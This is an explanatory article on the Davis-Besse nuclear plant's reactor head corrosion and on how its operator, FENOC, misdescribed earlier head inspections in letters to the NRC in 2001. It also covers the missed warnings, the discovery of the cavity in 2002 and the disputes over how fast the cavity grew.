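# Davis-Besse: Reactor Head Corrosion and False Statements to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

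## What happened at Davis-Besse, and why did the regulator rely on the company's word?

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power station on Lake Erie in Ohio, about 20 miles east of Toledo. In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect the steel lid of the reactor vessel for cracked tubes by the end of the year, or to explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a shutdown already planned for the spring. Over the autumn it sent the NRC a series of letters that misdescribed its earlier inspections of the lid, and the NRC agreed to a shutdown in mid-February 2002. A few weeks into that shutdown, workers found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure.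 In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), called this the most serious safety issue in the US commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. FENOC later accepted the penalties announced in the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), and juries convicted two of its former employees of deceiving the NRC.

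### The reactor and its lid

Davis-Besse has a pressurised water reactor, in which the water that cools the uranium fuel is kept under so much pressure that it does not boil. The fuel heats this coolant to about 600 degrees Fahrenheit, at a pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch, by the Justice Department's figures. Pipes carry the coolant to a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbines.

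Operators control the nuclear reaction by lowering control rods into the core, where the rods absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. For finer adjustment, they add boric acid to the coolant, because boron also absorbs neutrons. But when the acid is wet and concentrated, it dissolves carbon steel, which makes up most of the reactor vessel. A stainless steel lining, called the cladding, protects the inside of the vessel from the acid. The outside has no such protection because coolant should never reach it. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) notes that the designers intended the cladding to resist corrosion, not to hold the vessel together.

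The lid, or vessel head, was a dome 18 feet across and 6 inches thick, weighing 80 tons, according to GAO. Sixty-nine tubes about four inches wide, called nozzles, passed through it. Control rods ran through 61, seven were spares and one was a vent. Welds on the underside of the head held the nozzles in place.

The vessel, the head and the nozzles form one of three barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public. The other two are the metal tubing around the fuel and the containment, a steel shell inside a thick concrete building. NRC rules allow small coolant leaks from sources such as valves and gaskets, up to one gallon a minute if the source is unidentified, but none through the metal of the vessel, head or nozzles. An operator who finds a leak through the metal has 36 hours to shut down the reactor.

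### The company, the regulator and the view from outside

FENOC, a subsidiary of the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy, was responsible for meeting the plant's obligations to the NRC. The Atomic Energy Act makes a plant's operator primarily responsible for running it safely. The NRC writes the rules, issues licences, inspects plants and can order them to close. In 2004 it had about 2,900 employees and oversaw 104 licensed reactors at 65 sites. It also stations its own staff, known as resident inspectors, at every operating plant. Davis-Besse had two during its 2000 refuelling, supported by a regional office in Lisle, Illinois.

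The agency had people on the site all along, but it still needed letters from the company to learn what the vessel head looked like, largely because the head was hard to inspect. The best account is in the opinion of the federal appeals court that heard one of the criminal cases, which the NRC (2010) attached to a legal filing. Davis-Besse shut down for refuelling every two years, and these outages were the main chance to inspect anything that people could not approach while the reactor was running. Insulation sat over the dome, leaving a gap that narrowed to two inches at the top. Crews looked into the gap by pushing a camera on a pole through 18 openings around the base, each five inches by seven, but the camera could not reach the very top of the dome. Radiation also limited the time crews could safely spend there, and in 1996 the whole inspection had to be done in one hour.

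The only records left from each outage were a videotape and an engineer's written report. In the autumn of 2001, while the reactor was running, those tapes and reports were the only direct evidence of the head's condition, and FENOC held them.

The NRC also relied on the company because its inspectors check only a sample of reported problems. A plant's staff typically write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention, and the inspectors follow up the ones that look most important for safety, a policy the NRC calls "risk-informed". Boric acid on a vessel head did not rank high. GAO also found that the regional office had no senior project engineer to devote to Davis-Besse during the refuelling outages of 1998 and 2000, which reduced the hours of inspection. A FENOC official told GAO about showing one resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head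 in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that they would not have seemed significant at the time and that it would have been natural to assume the company would clean the head before restarting.

The NRC and GAO disagreed about how far this excuses the agency. Commenting on a draft of GAO's report, the NRC (2004) objected that the auditors had omitted the basic point that the agency "must rely heavily on our licensees" for complete and accurate information. GAO added a passage on the operators' duty to provide such information, but also wrote that the NRC should not rely too much on that duty. The access problems partly support the NRC, since they explain why its staff had not examined the reactor head themselves. But they hardly explain why a photograph of rust on the head would have prompted no questions.

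### The duty to tell the truth

A regulator that relies on a company's word needs the law to penalize false reports, and three provisions applied to what FENOC wrote. Paragraph (f) of the NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses* requires an operator to answer the agency's requests with written statements under oath or affirmation, so that the commissioners can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires the information an operator provides to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully conceal a material fact from the federal government or make a materially false statement to it.

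Section 50.9 doesn't mention intent, so an honest mistake or an omission can breach it, whereas Section 1001 applies only to people who acted knowingly. That difference shaped what later happened to the individuals in the case.

The oath also has a weakness, because the senior officer who normally signs it has rarely handled the camera and swears to what the engineers have reported. The NRC's *RIS 01-018* (2001), a notice to operators about oaths, explains that the signer is normally a senior officer such as the site vice president, and that the main purpose of an oath is to "heighten the signer's awareness of the legal obligation to tell the truth". The agency sent the notice on 22 August 2001, by coincidence less than three weeks after the request that FENOC would have to answer.

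### The cracks at Oconee

The nozzles are made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that engineers had known since the 1980s can crack under stress in hot reactor water. NRC staff concluded in 1993 that the cracking was no immediate danger. They expected the cracks to run lengthwise along the tube and a cracked nozzle to leak so heavily that crews would notice long before it failed.

Inspections at the Oconee station in South Carolina contradicted both expectations, according to Bulletin 2001-01 (NRC, 2001), the formal request at the centre of the Davis-Besse case. In February 2001 the plant's owner, Duke Energy, examined the vessel head of Oconee's third reactor. Workers had cleaned it during the previous outage, so fresh residue stood out. They saw boric acid deposits of less than a cubic inch at nine of the 69 nozzles. Further tests on those nine gave 47 indications of cracking. During the repairs,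 Duke found that two of the nozzles each had a crack just above the weld that ran about 165 degrees around the tube, nearly half its circumference. One of these cracks went through the wall. Ultrasonic tests had already picked up signals in the same areas, but Duke's analysts had dismissed them as inconsequential.

A lengthwise crack in a nozzle leaks coolant but leaves the tube in one piece. A crack around the tube, above the weld, is more dangerous because it separates the upper part of the nozzle from the weld that anchors it. Coolant at 2,000 pounds per square inch pushes up on a four-inch tube with a force of roughly 25,000 pounds. If the crack grows until the remaining metal can't resist that force, the nozzle shoots out of the head. It can take a control rod with it, and the reactor loses coolant through the hole.

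The tiny deposits were just as worrying. If a crack halfway around a nozzle produced less than a cubic inch of residue, nobody would see the residue on a head already covered with old boric acid. NRC staff made this point in the bulletin and added that operators should assume any deposit came from a cracked nozzle unless they could trace it to something else.

### What Bulletin 2001-01 asked for

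The NRC issued the bulletin on 3 August 2001. It sorted reactors using an industry model that estimated how many more years at full power each would need to match the time at temperature that Oconee's third reactor had already accumulated. Reactors less than five years away, including Davis-Besse, counted as highly susceptible. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both Davis-Besse and Oconee. The agency did not put much faith in the ranking. An earlier industry model had placed an Arkansas reactor more than 15 years from trouble, but its nozzles had already cracked.

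For highly susceptible plants, the NRC wanted a "qualified visual examination" of every nozzle, meaning one that could reliably detect leakage, with no insulation or old deposits blocking the view. It gave operators 30 days to reply. Among other things, they had to describe every inspection of the head and nozzles in the past four years, including its scope, its findings and anything that had blocked the view of the bare metal. For Davis-Besse, this covered the inspections during the 1998 and 2000 outages.

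An operator that did not plan to inspect before 31 December 2001 had to explain why it concluded that the plant would keep meeting the regulations until the inspection. Operators had this option because a bulletin only requires them to respond, and the NRC would have needed to issue an order to make them inspect. GAO found that the NRC had ordered a running plant to shut down only once in its history, in 1987, after inspectors learned that control room staff at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty.

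All but two of the highly susceptible reactors had inspection plans that met the deadline. The operator of D.C. Cook's second reactor asked to wait until mid-January, and the NRC agreed because that reactor had been idle for about a month in the autumn and its nozzles had aged less. FENOC asked to wait until April. Davis-Besse had not had a similar shutdown, so FENOC's case depended heavily on the findings of earlier inspections, which only people who worked for FENOC could describe.

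### Timeline, 1996 to 2010

- 1996: In a refuelling outage, a crew films part of the Davis-Besse vessel head in one hour.
- 1998: Engineers record boric acid over most of the head.
- April 2000: Deposits keep the camera out of five of the 18 openings. The plant restarts with some of them still on the head.
- February to April 2001: Duke Energy finds cracks running around nozzles at Oconee.
- 3 August 2001: The NRC issues Bulletin 2001-01.
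- 4 September 2001: FENOC sends its first reply. Four more of these numbered "serial letters" follow on 17 October, 30 October (two) and 1 November, and prosecutors later base their charges on the five.
- 28 September 2001: NRC staff urge FENOC to shut down before the end of the year.
- 28 November 2001: FENOC offers to shut down on 16 February 2002. The NRC accepts on 4 December.
- 16 February 2002: The plant shuts down.
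- 5 to 8 March 2002: FENOC discovers the cavity. A task force of the NRC dates this to 5 March, while other agency documents give dates up to 8 March, apparently because the discovery came in steps: a nozzle tipped over during repairs, and the crew saw the hole only after clearing away the boric acid.
- 13 March 2002: The agency makes any restart subject to its approval, as the NRC (2002) confirmed in its inspection team's report.
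- 22 April 2002: Investigators begin to examine whether FENOC gave complete and accurate information. According to a later order by the NRC, they report on 22 August 2003, and the agency gives the findings to federal prosecutors.
- September 2002: FENOC dismisses two engineers, Andrew Siemaszko and Prasoon Goyal. On 30 September the task force delivers 51 recommendations, which the agency lists in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.
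- March 2004: The NRC approves the restart, two years after the discovery.
- April 2005: The NRC orders three people, Siemaszko among them, out of licensed nuclear work for five years.
- January 2006: The NRC issues a similar order against David Geisen, who had managed design engineering at the plant. A grand jury indicts Geisen, Siemaszko and a contractor, Rodney Cook, and FENOC signs a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back charges while the company meets conditions.
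- October 2007: A jury convicts Geisen on three counts and acquits Cook. The judge passes sentence on 1 May 2008, as the department reported in the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).
- February 2009: Siemaszko appeals against his own conviction. The NRC's digest wrongly has one jury convicting both men in 2007; the appeals court, in a passage quoted in *Nuclear Regs, False Statements, and Boric Acid Corrosion* (2010), describes a separate and later trial.
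- August 2009: A licensing board within the NRC sets aside the order against Geisen.
- February 2010: Davis-Besse shuts down for refuelling, and inspectors go on to find flaws in 24 nozzles of the replacement vessel head.
- 15 July 2010: The appeals court upholds both convictions.

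## How did leaking coolant eat through the reactor head without being recognised?

The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor head started with leaking cracks in a few nozzles near the top of the dome. Plant staff saw signs of trouble for years, including rust-coloured acid on the head, but attributed nearly all of them to a different and less serious leak.

### From a crack to a cavity

Bergendahl's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), the company's root cause report, which the plant's vice president sent to the NRC, attributed the cracking to stress corrosion. This needs a susceptible metal, a constant pull on that metal and an aggressive liquid. The pull came from the welds, which shrank as they cooled. Because the thick head barely gives, the shrinking welds pulled the thin nozzle walls outwards and left them under tension. The liquid was hot reactor water, which ran at 605 degrees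 Fahrenheit at Davis-Besse, three or four degrees hotter than at similar plants.

The nozzle metal was also prone to cracking. Nozzles 1 to 5, at the centre of the dome, came from one batch of Alloy 600 that had leaked more often than any other batch in the industry. The NRC's inspection team added that the manufacturer had heat-treated its nozzles at 1,600 to 1,700 degrees, when 1,850 to 1,950 would have made them more resistant to cracking.

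FENOC eventually found cracks in five nozzles. A crack leaks only if it rises above the weld, where it opens into the narrow gap between the nozzle and the head. The cracks in nozzles 5 and 47 did not reach that high, but nozzles 1, 2 and 3 had cracks that went through the wall and into the gap. The longest, in nozzle 3, reached about 1.2 inches above the weld.

When coolant enters the gap, its pressure drops sharply and much of it flashes to steam. Inside the reactor, the boric acid in the coolant is too dilute to do much harm, at no more than 2,000 parts per million, but it becomes concentrated as the steam leaves it behind. Dry white crystals of the acid hardly affect hot steel. Above about 365 degrees, though, boric acid can melt into a thick fluid that still holds 8 to 14 per cent water, which the inspection team noted can be highly corrosive. The carbon steel keeps dissolving as long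 as the leak keeps the acid wet. The cavity stopped growing only when it reached the stainless steel cladding.

Estimates of how fast leaking coolant corrodes a reactor head varied widely. In 1993 the owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants assumed that a leaking nozzle would corrode away about one cubic inch of the head's steel a year, based on a mock-up of a different component. They concluded that a leaking plant would stay within structural limits for at least six years. In November 2001 the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research consortium, published a test with a more realistic nozzle, in which the acid ate up to 2.37 inches into the steel in a year. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) gives a rate of about 4 inches a year from representative tests. The task force found that some people in the agency knew of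 those results but most of the staff did not.

Nobody measured the cavity while it was growing, so investigators had to infer when the damage began. The company's investigators estimated from videos of the head and maintenance records that a nozzle had begun to leak between 1994 and 1996. A typical crack grows about 4 millimetres a year, and the nozzle wall is 16 millimetres thick, so the cracking probably began around 1990, give or take three years. In a preliminary memorandum, they put the average corrosion rate at 2 inches a year. The NRC's inspection team broadly agreed, and concluded from rust found around the plant that the corrosion had been under way for at least four years, since early 1998 or before.

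The leak was small by the plant's usual standards. FENOC's investigators attributed between 0.1 and 0.2 gallons a minute to the nozzles in late 2001, when the leak was largest. This was well within the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute for unidentified leaks, so an operator watching only the leak rate would have had no reason to shut down.

### The other leak

Each nozzle ends above the insulation in a flange, a bolted joint that connects it to the machinery that moves a control rod. The gaskets in these joints had leaked for years. Plant staff counted 22 leaking flanges in 1990, 21 in 1991, 14 in 1993 and eight in 1994. Coolant from the flanges ran down through gaps in the insulation and dried on the head, leaving boric acid. Staff were used to seeing it there, and in their experience it had never damaged the steel.

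Other beliefs made this explanation easier to accept. Industry calculations suggested that nozzles at the edge of the dome would crack before those at the centre. Davis-Besse was several years younger than Oconee, and Oconee had not yet had serious trouble. Engineers also cited industry guidance that a layer of acid might shield the steel by keeping water away from it.

The plant's own procedure gave a way to tell harmless deposits from dangerous ones by colour. The flanges were mostly stainless steel, so their leaks normally left white or pale residue. Red or brown residue meant that something was corroding. By 1996 the plant had fitted new gaskets to the last of the old flanges, and that year's inspections found no flange leaks. If the flanges were the only source, acid should have stopped building up on the head, but the inspection team found that it increased from 1994 to 1996 and again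 from 1996 to 1998.

### The warnings, 1996 to 1999

Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who ran the 1996 inspection, could see only part of the head. The deposits in the video were mostly white, loose powder and lumps, with a brown stain at one nozzle near the edge. Goyal attributed them to flange leaks, according to the appeals court opinion attached to the NRC's filing. But the plant's report on the problem said they could also have come from a cracked nozzle, and warned that old acid made it hard to tell the two apart. Managers accepted the report, commenting that nozzle cracking was "of course a significant issue" but its probability was "relatively low". They asked for the head to be cleaned as well as possible so that staff could spot a leak if a nozzle did crack, but a vacuum cleaner failed to remove the acid near the centre.

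In 1998 an uneven layer of acid, which had turned rust brown, covered the central area of the head. The staff called these "old deposits", cleaned the head "as best as we can", and relied on the 1996 analysis to justify leaving the rest. They found one leaking flange, on nozzle 31, and did not repair it because the leak was small. The inspection team later counted that decision among the causes of the accident because the flange kept depositing acid, which hid the leakage from below.

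Over the following year, evidence appeared elsewhere in the containment building. The building's air coolers draw heat and moisture out of the air with banks of finned tubes that carry cold water, and if coolant leaks as a mist, boric acid collects on the fins. Staff had to clean the coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. This time the known cause was a modification to the relief valves on the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. The modification vented leakage straight into the building, and the unidentified leak rate rose as high as 0.8 gallons a minute.

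Staff fixed the valve problem in May 1999, but the leak rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, above its old level of less than 0.1. The coolers needed cleaning again in June and July, and the acid that came off one of them was now rust-coloured. FENOC's staff assumed the colour came from corrosion of the coolers themselves and from ageing of the acid.

The most specific warning came from the filters on the radiation monitors that sample the building's air. Staff normally changed them once a month. From May 1999 they had to change them every one to three weeks, and by November sometimes every day or two, because a yellowish-brown material was clogging them. An outside laboratory identified the material as iron oxide and reported that it "probably was formed from a very small steam leak". The laboratory thought it unlikely that the rust came from general corrosion of bare metal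 in the building. FENOC installed large air filters, which removed some of the particles from the air, and sent people into the building to look for the source, but they found nothing definite.

The flange theory did not explain all this well, because flanges had leaked for most of the 1990s without fouling the coolers. The inspection team considered the rust of 1999 a missed opportunity to find the cavity. It also accepted that changes in the leak rate alone could not have revealed a cracked nozzle, because a small leak would be lost among ordinary fluctuations. The signs were persuasive only when taken together. After the discovery, FirstEnergy conceded that the problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

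### The hold on the reactor in April 2000

By the next refuelling outage, the acid had hardened into brown and red deposits that staff compared to lava. The deposits were more than an inch thick over much of the head. Crews broke pieces off with crowbars and sprayed the rest with hot water. One member of the cleaning crew later testified that there was far more of it than in any earlier outage.

Staff identified five leaking flanges, four of which showed clear evidence of a failed gasket. So much acid had piled up under the fifth, on nozzle 3, that nobody could inspect it properly, and staff concluded that it must be leaking too. They apparently did not consider that the acid might have come up from the nozzle below, where workers later found the cavity.

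Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of inspecting and cleaning the head, wrote in a formal report that it should be free of deposits so that the nozzles could be inspected adequately. He then placed a hold that prevented the plant from restarting until the problem was dealt with. David Geisen, the design engineering manager, lifted the hold on the basis that the head would be clean before the reactor restarted. But the cleaning was never finished, and a video made afterwards showed a thick layer of deposits still surrounding the nozzles at the centre.

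The hold was the strongest safeguard the plant used against the hidden leak, but it failed because it could be lifted without anyone showing that the head was clean. GAO found that work orders and later company reports indicated that the cleaning had been done. The plant's system for tracking problems contained no record of how much acid remained or what it might be doing to the steel. The plant had also repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings that would have made a complete cleaning practical.

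The signs continued after the restart. Staff cleaned the air coolers eight more times between June 2000 and May 2001. The coolers then suddenly stopped needing cleaning, although workers removed fifteen five-gallon buckets of boric acid from them and their ducts at the next outage.

### What the NRC's inspectors saw

The NRC had much of the same information. Its inspectors wrote about the clogged filters in 1999, but described them as a "distraction to plant personnel". They also concluded that the company's repairs that year had effectively reduced the leakage.

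One resident inspector reportedly saw photographs of the rusty head in 2000. A second told GAO that he reviewed all the plant's reports of such problems and had quite possibly read the one about the head. He would have expected the matter to be settled before the restart because the company planned to clean the head. Both inspectors therefore relied on the same promise that had led to the hold being lifted, and neither checked whether the company had kept it.

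The information was also poorly shared within the NRC. The agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, investigated the 2000 outage and reported in October 2003. According to GAO's account of that report, the regional branch chief whose staff oversaw the head inspection did not know about the acid leakage, the fouled coolers or the clogged filters, and might have sent inspectors to look into them if he had. Senior managers in the region were also largely unaware. The regional inspector covering the outage told GAO that they had not known about the NRC's bulletins and letters on boric acid corrosion, although the agency issued only about six such documents a year on all subjects.

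In spring 2000 the NRC introduced an oversight system that further reduced what inspectors reported. They could include only matters of more than minor significance, and leakage below the limit didn't qualify. The problem therefore disappeared from inspection reports just as the deposits on the head became obvious. Under the new system the plant received only green ratings, the best available, until the cavity was discovered.

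Samuel Collins (2004), a senior NRC official, agreed in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* that the agency needed to become better at identifying such problems. The inspector general, Hubert Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, took the reply to acknowledge "an institutional failure on the part of the NRC". That seems fairer than blaming the two resident inspectors, who lacked the training to recognise what they saw. The specialists who might have recognised it never heard about it.

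### The discovery

When Davis-Besse shut down in February 2002, the acid around 12 nozzles near the centre was several inches thick, and the camera could not get through. But FENOC had promised the NRC a more thorough examination, and it tested all 69 nozzles with ultrasound from below. On 27 February, before anyone knew about the cavity, it told the agency that nozzles 1, 2 and 3 had cracks through the wall, and it planned to repair them.

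The repair involved boring out the cracked lower part of each nozzle by remote control and welding the remainder back to the head. On 5 March, as the machine cut upwards past the weld of nozzle 3, it unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. Workers stopped and withdrew it, and found that the nozzle had tilted and was leaning against its neighbour. NRC staff pointed out in a brochure, *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, that sound steel should have held the nozzle in place. Crews then pulled out the nozzle, washed away the acid with hot water under pressure, and found a hole in the head on the downhill side of where the nozzle had stood.

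Published dimensions of the cavity differ. The NRC's inspection team reported that it was 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide, while the company's root cause report gave 6.6 inches by 4 to 5. The NRC put the area at about 30 square inches in one document and 20 to 30 in another. A later laboratory examination found that the cavity was about 8 inches long. Part of the difference probably comes from where people measured, since the cavity was wider at the top and undercut at one end. All the accounts agree that the acid had gone through more than six inches of steel. The remaining cladding was between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick, and the pressure below had pushed it up by about an eighth of an inch, which raised the question of how long it would have held.

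A second, much smaller cavity, less than half an inch deep, had formed beside nozzle 2. It was deepest below the surface, so a camera inspection of the top of the head might have missed the worst of it. A US Energy Department note, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, describes the main cavity as a chance find. A planned inspection revealed the cracks, but the main cavity was discovered because a nozzle moved.

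### Did the cavity grow slowly or suddenly?

In May 2002, FENOC's managers acknowledged in slides for a meeting with the NRC that inadequate inspection had prevented early detection of the problem and so allowed "prolonged boric acid corrosion" (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002, *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*).

Four years later, a study prepared for FENOC's insurance claim suggested the opposite. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, completed it in December 2006. NRC staff asked for the sections containing its main conclusions and arranged a conference call with FENOC and the consultants. Jim Powers, a FENOC director, supplied the sections in March 2007 (Powers, 2007, *Davis-Besse; Exponent Report Sections 2 and 10*).

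Exponent's argument started from tests that Argonne National Laboratory had done for the NRC on metal from nozzle 3. Cracks grew through the metal three to four times faster than the root cause report had assumed. From this, Exponent calculated that the main crack only rose above the weld in spring 1999 and was leaking just 0.0004 gallons a minute a year later. By October 2001 the leak had reached 0.02 gallons a minute. (Exponent called this a 500-fold increase, but its own figures give 50.) The surrounding steel could no longer boil off all the water, so the acid stayed wet. The growing cavity then uncovered a second opening, a crack in the weld, and the leak jumped to about 0.16 gallons a minute. Fast jets of water and steam helped wet, molten acid strip away the steel, and most of the cavity formed between October or November 2001 and February 2002.

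Some of the evidence suggests that the cavity grew quickly at the end. The plant's unidentified leak rate rose in October 2001 by roughly the amount Exponent calculated, and the undercut at the bottom of the cavity suggests rapid erosion there. The laboratory examination found that about 195 cubic inches of steel had been lost. Losing that much at the rate the plant owners had assumed in 1993 would have taken about 180 years.

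The NRC's staff had also considered that the corrosion might have accelerated late. In a December 2002 risk assessment, which Exponent quoted, they wrote that growth might have reached 7 inches a year in its last stages. At that rate, the main part of the cavity could have started in the second half of the final operating cycle, the period between refuellings. According to the same assessment, the company's root cause report gave a maximum rate of about 4 inches a year, near the end. Exponent presented the staff's view as similar to its own, but the staff had only raised a possibility about the last stages, while Exponent was making a firm claim about nearly the whole cavity.

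Exponent's timetable does not easily account for the rust. Iron oxide began to clog the filters in May 1999, when, by Exponent's estimate, the crack had only just passed the weld and was not yet leaking. The deposits on the head had turned brown a year earlier. If the rust did not come from corrosion of the head at nozzle 3, it must have come from other steel, and FENOC had searched for such a source without finding one. The study's purpose is also a reason for caution. Exponent insisted that the damage was sudden, unforeseeable and not "ordinary wear and tear", which are the points a company would want to establish in an insurance claim. The evidence best fits corrosion that had begun slowly by 1999 and became much faster towards the end.

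The dispute matters most for the outage of April 2000. John Grobe, a senior official in the NRC's regional office, told reporters that identifying the problem earlier would have prevented damage on this scale. Exponent, however, estimated that nozzle 3 had by then released no more than a cubic inch of acid, which the flange leaks would have buried, and that no available method would have detected the tiny cavity.

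Even if that is right, the crack was there. It stood about half an inch above the weld by Exponent's calculation, and ultrasonic tests like those FENOC used in 2002 might have found it, though few American plants ran such tests at the time. Duke's workers at Oconee had also noticed a similar amount of residue, about a cubic inch, on a head they had cleaned beforehand. Staff at Davis-Besse had no chance of noticing so little because of the old acid and the flange they had left unrepaired in 1998.

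Exponent's account makes the company's conduct in the autumn of 2001 look worse than the account it replaced. If Exponent was right, most of the steel disappeared while FENOC was writing to the NRC to argue that the inspection could wait. Under the earlier account, the cavity had grown steadily since 1998, so a few more months of operation would have added only modestly to the existing damage.

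## What did the company tell the regulator, and which statements were untrue?

FENOC told the NRC that its 1996, 1998 and 2000 inspections had together covered nearly every nozzle and found no sign of a leak. The inspection videos showed far fewer nozzles, some of them buried under boric acid deposits. The company made its case in five serial letters between 4 September and 1 November 2001, and in calls and meetings.

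Few people now dispute that the statements were inaccurate. According to the Justice Department, FENOC admitted in 2006 that the government could prove the company's employees "knowingly made false representations". David Geisen, the manager who presented much of the material, conceded at trial that he had given the NRC false information, but denied knowing at the time that it was false.

### What FENOC's own files contained

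In June 2001, more than a month before the bulletin, Geisen approved a memorandum by Prasoon Goyal on the cracks at Oconee. According to Cruden, Ballantine and colleagues in *Answering Brief for the United States*, the prosecution's brief in Geisen's appeal, Goyal calculated that Davis-Besse's nozzles were about two and a half years of operation behind Oconee's and concluded that inspecting them could wait until the spring of 2002. But he also wrote that a large leak from a flange had prevented a detailed inspection of the nozzles in 2000. Goyal testified that senior managers had asked for the memorandum to have a justification ready if the plant had to shut down earlier for an unrelated reason.

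Other documents described the access problem just as plainly. *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Katyal, Moreno and Smeltzer, which the government filed when Geisen took his case to the Supreme Court, says that a project review group at the plant had recommended cutting larger openings because the existing ones gave access to less than half of the head. On 11 August, eight days after the bulletin, Goyal reminded Geisen and others by email that crews could not clean the head through the "mouse holes" and that Andrew Siemaszko wanted three large holes cut.

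The NRC had asked FENOC to describe anything that limited the view of the bare metal, and FENOC already had an accurate answer on file when it began writing its response.

### Drafting the first letter

FENOC hired Rodney Cook, a contractor, to assemble its reply. Siemaszko was to review the videotapes and write the passage on past inspections, and Goyal was to check it. The appeals court described the drafting in an opinion that the NRC attached to its filing. Siemaszko wrote in his first draft that 95 per cent of the nozzles had been inspected in 2000. Goyal questioned the figure because so much acid had been visible on top of the head, and Siemaszko changed it to a "majority". When Cook asked what "majority" meant, Siemaszko answered 90 per cent, and Goyal objected to that figure too.

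Some of the drafts survive because they became exhibits in the NRC's later case against Geisen. On 23 August, Cook sent colleagues a version with Goyal's comments and his own replies (Cook, 2001, *Serial 2731 8-23-01 Prasoon's comments and resolution*). It still included the figure of approximately 90 per cent and a statement that the two-inch gap between the head and its insulation "will not impede a qualified visual inspection".

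Goyal had proposed adding a sentence to the section on future plans, saying that if crews could not see all of a nozzle at the next outage, they would examine it by another method. Cook replied, "I left this out for the reasons of my previous e-mail". A later passage in the draft contained a similar promise to test the metal of any nozzle in an area the camera could not reach. The clean version that Cook (2001) circulated the same morning contained neither promise, although he had accepted Goyal's corrections on smaller points.

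Four days later, Cook (2001) told colleagues in *Serial 2731 8-27-01 Version 1 b* that he had deleted the 90 per cent figure and reworded the scope of the inspections to make clear that "not all of the head was accessible or inspected". He had changed the description of the inspected area from "the entire head (bare metal) area accessible through the weep holes" to the bare metal "that was accessible through the weep holes", the plant's term for the openings around the base.

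Cook's change removed a false number, and by his own account he meant it to disclose a limit on the inspection. But it left the NRC with no number. The only hint that crews had missed part of the head was the word "accessible". The same letter included an assurance that the gap "does not impede visual inspection". A reader who took both statements at face value would have concluded that the camera could reach the whole head.

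FENOC sent the letter, serial 2731, on 4 September. The letter described the 1998 deposits as an uneven layer with some lumps and the 2000 deposits as "some accumulation". It did not mention the lava-like deposits, the crowbars or the acid that crews had left behind. FENOC also promised that existing deposits would not compromise the next inspection.

### The green sheet

Each serial letter had a cover document, known as the green sheet, that listed the employees who had contributed to the letter or reviewed it. Each of them signed and dated the sheet before the letter went out.

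The people who signed had different ideas of what a signature meant. Goyal testified that he was uncomfortable signing for the first letter because it misrepresented how thorough the inspections and cleaning had been, but he eventually signed. Geisen signed for himself on 28 August and two days later for his supervisor, Steven Moffitt, the director of technical services. He testified that he would have looked through the passages about the plant's design to "make sure that they sounded right", and would have checked that the appropriate members of his staff had signed.

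Prosecutors held Geisen responsible for more than that. He admitted in court that whether a camera could reach the nozzles was a design matter, so the sentence about the gap fell within even his own narrow description of the job.

Guy Campbell, the site vice president, signed last, under oath. Cook's drafts included a statement for him to swear that the contents were "true and correct to the best of my knowledge, information and belief". Campbell relied on the reviewers, and Geisen relied partly on his staff's signatures. Goyal had doubts but signed too, so the green sheet did not show them. A complete set of signatures was evidence that the letter had gone to the right offices, but not that anyone had compared the text with the tapes.

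### From "100 percent" to 65 of 69

NRC staff found the first letter incomplete and confusing, especially about how much of the head FENOC had inspected. On 28 September Brian Sheron, the NRC official in charge of the bulletin responses, called Campbell and told him the plant needed a better justification or would face an order to shut down in December. Managers, particularly Geisen, then became more involved in answering the agency.

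On 3 October Geisen told NRC staff in a conference call that FENOC had inspected 100 per cent of the head, and that acid had hampered the view of only five or six nozzles. Nobody had yet gone through the tapes nozzle by nozzle. Geisen gave Siemaszko that task after the call, according to Katyal and colleagues.

On 11 October, before Siemaszko had finished his table, Geisen and other managers briefed the commissioners' technical assistants at the NRC's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. On a slide that Geisen had compiled, FENOC claimed to have "verified" from the 1998 or 2000 videos that every nozzle was free of "popcorn", the small deposits that had revealed the cracks at Oconee.

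Back in Ohio, Geisen told Moffitt that the slide was wrong because the 1998 and 2000 videos did not cover every nozzle, and that FENOC would have to base its claim of a complete inspection on the 1996 inspection instead. Moffitt testified that they decided to correct the error in later submissions. Geisen's lawyers cited the correction as a sign of good faith, but it is weaker evidence of that because the new claim was also untrue and unsupported. FENOC had not mentioned the 1996 inspection in its first letter.

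FENOC sent the correction on 17 October in the second letter, serial 2735. It acknowledged that crews had viewed only 50 of the 69 nozzles in 1998 and 45 in 2000, because acid had obscured the rest. But it also wrote that they had viewed 65 in 1996, and that the three inspections together amounted to "a whole head visual inspection".

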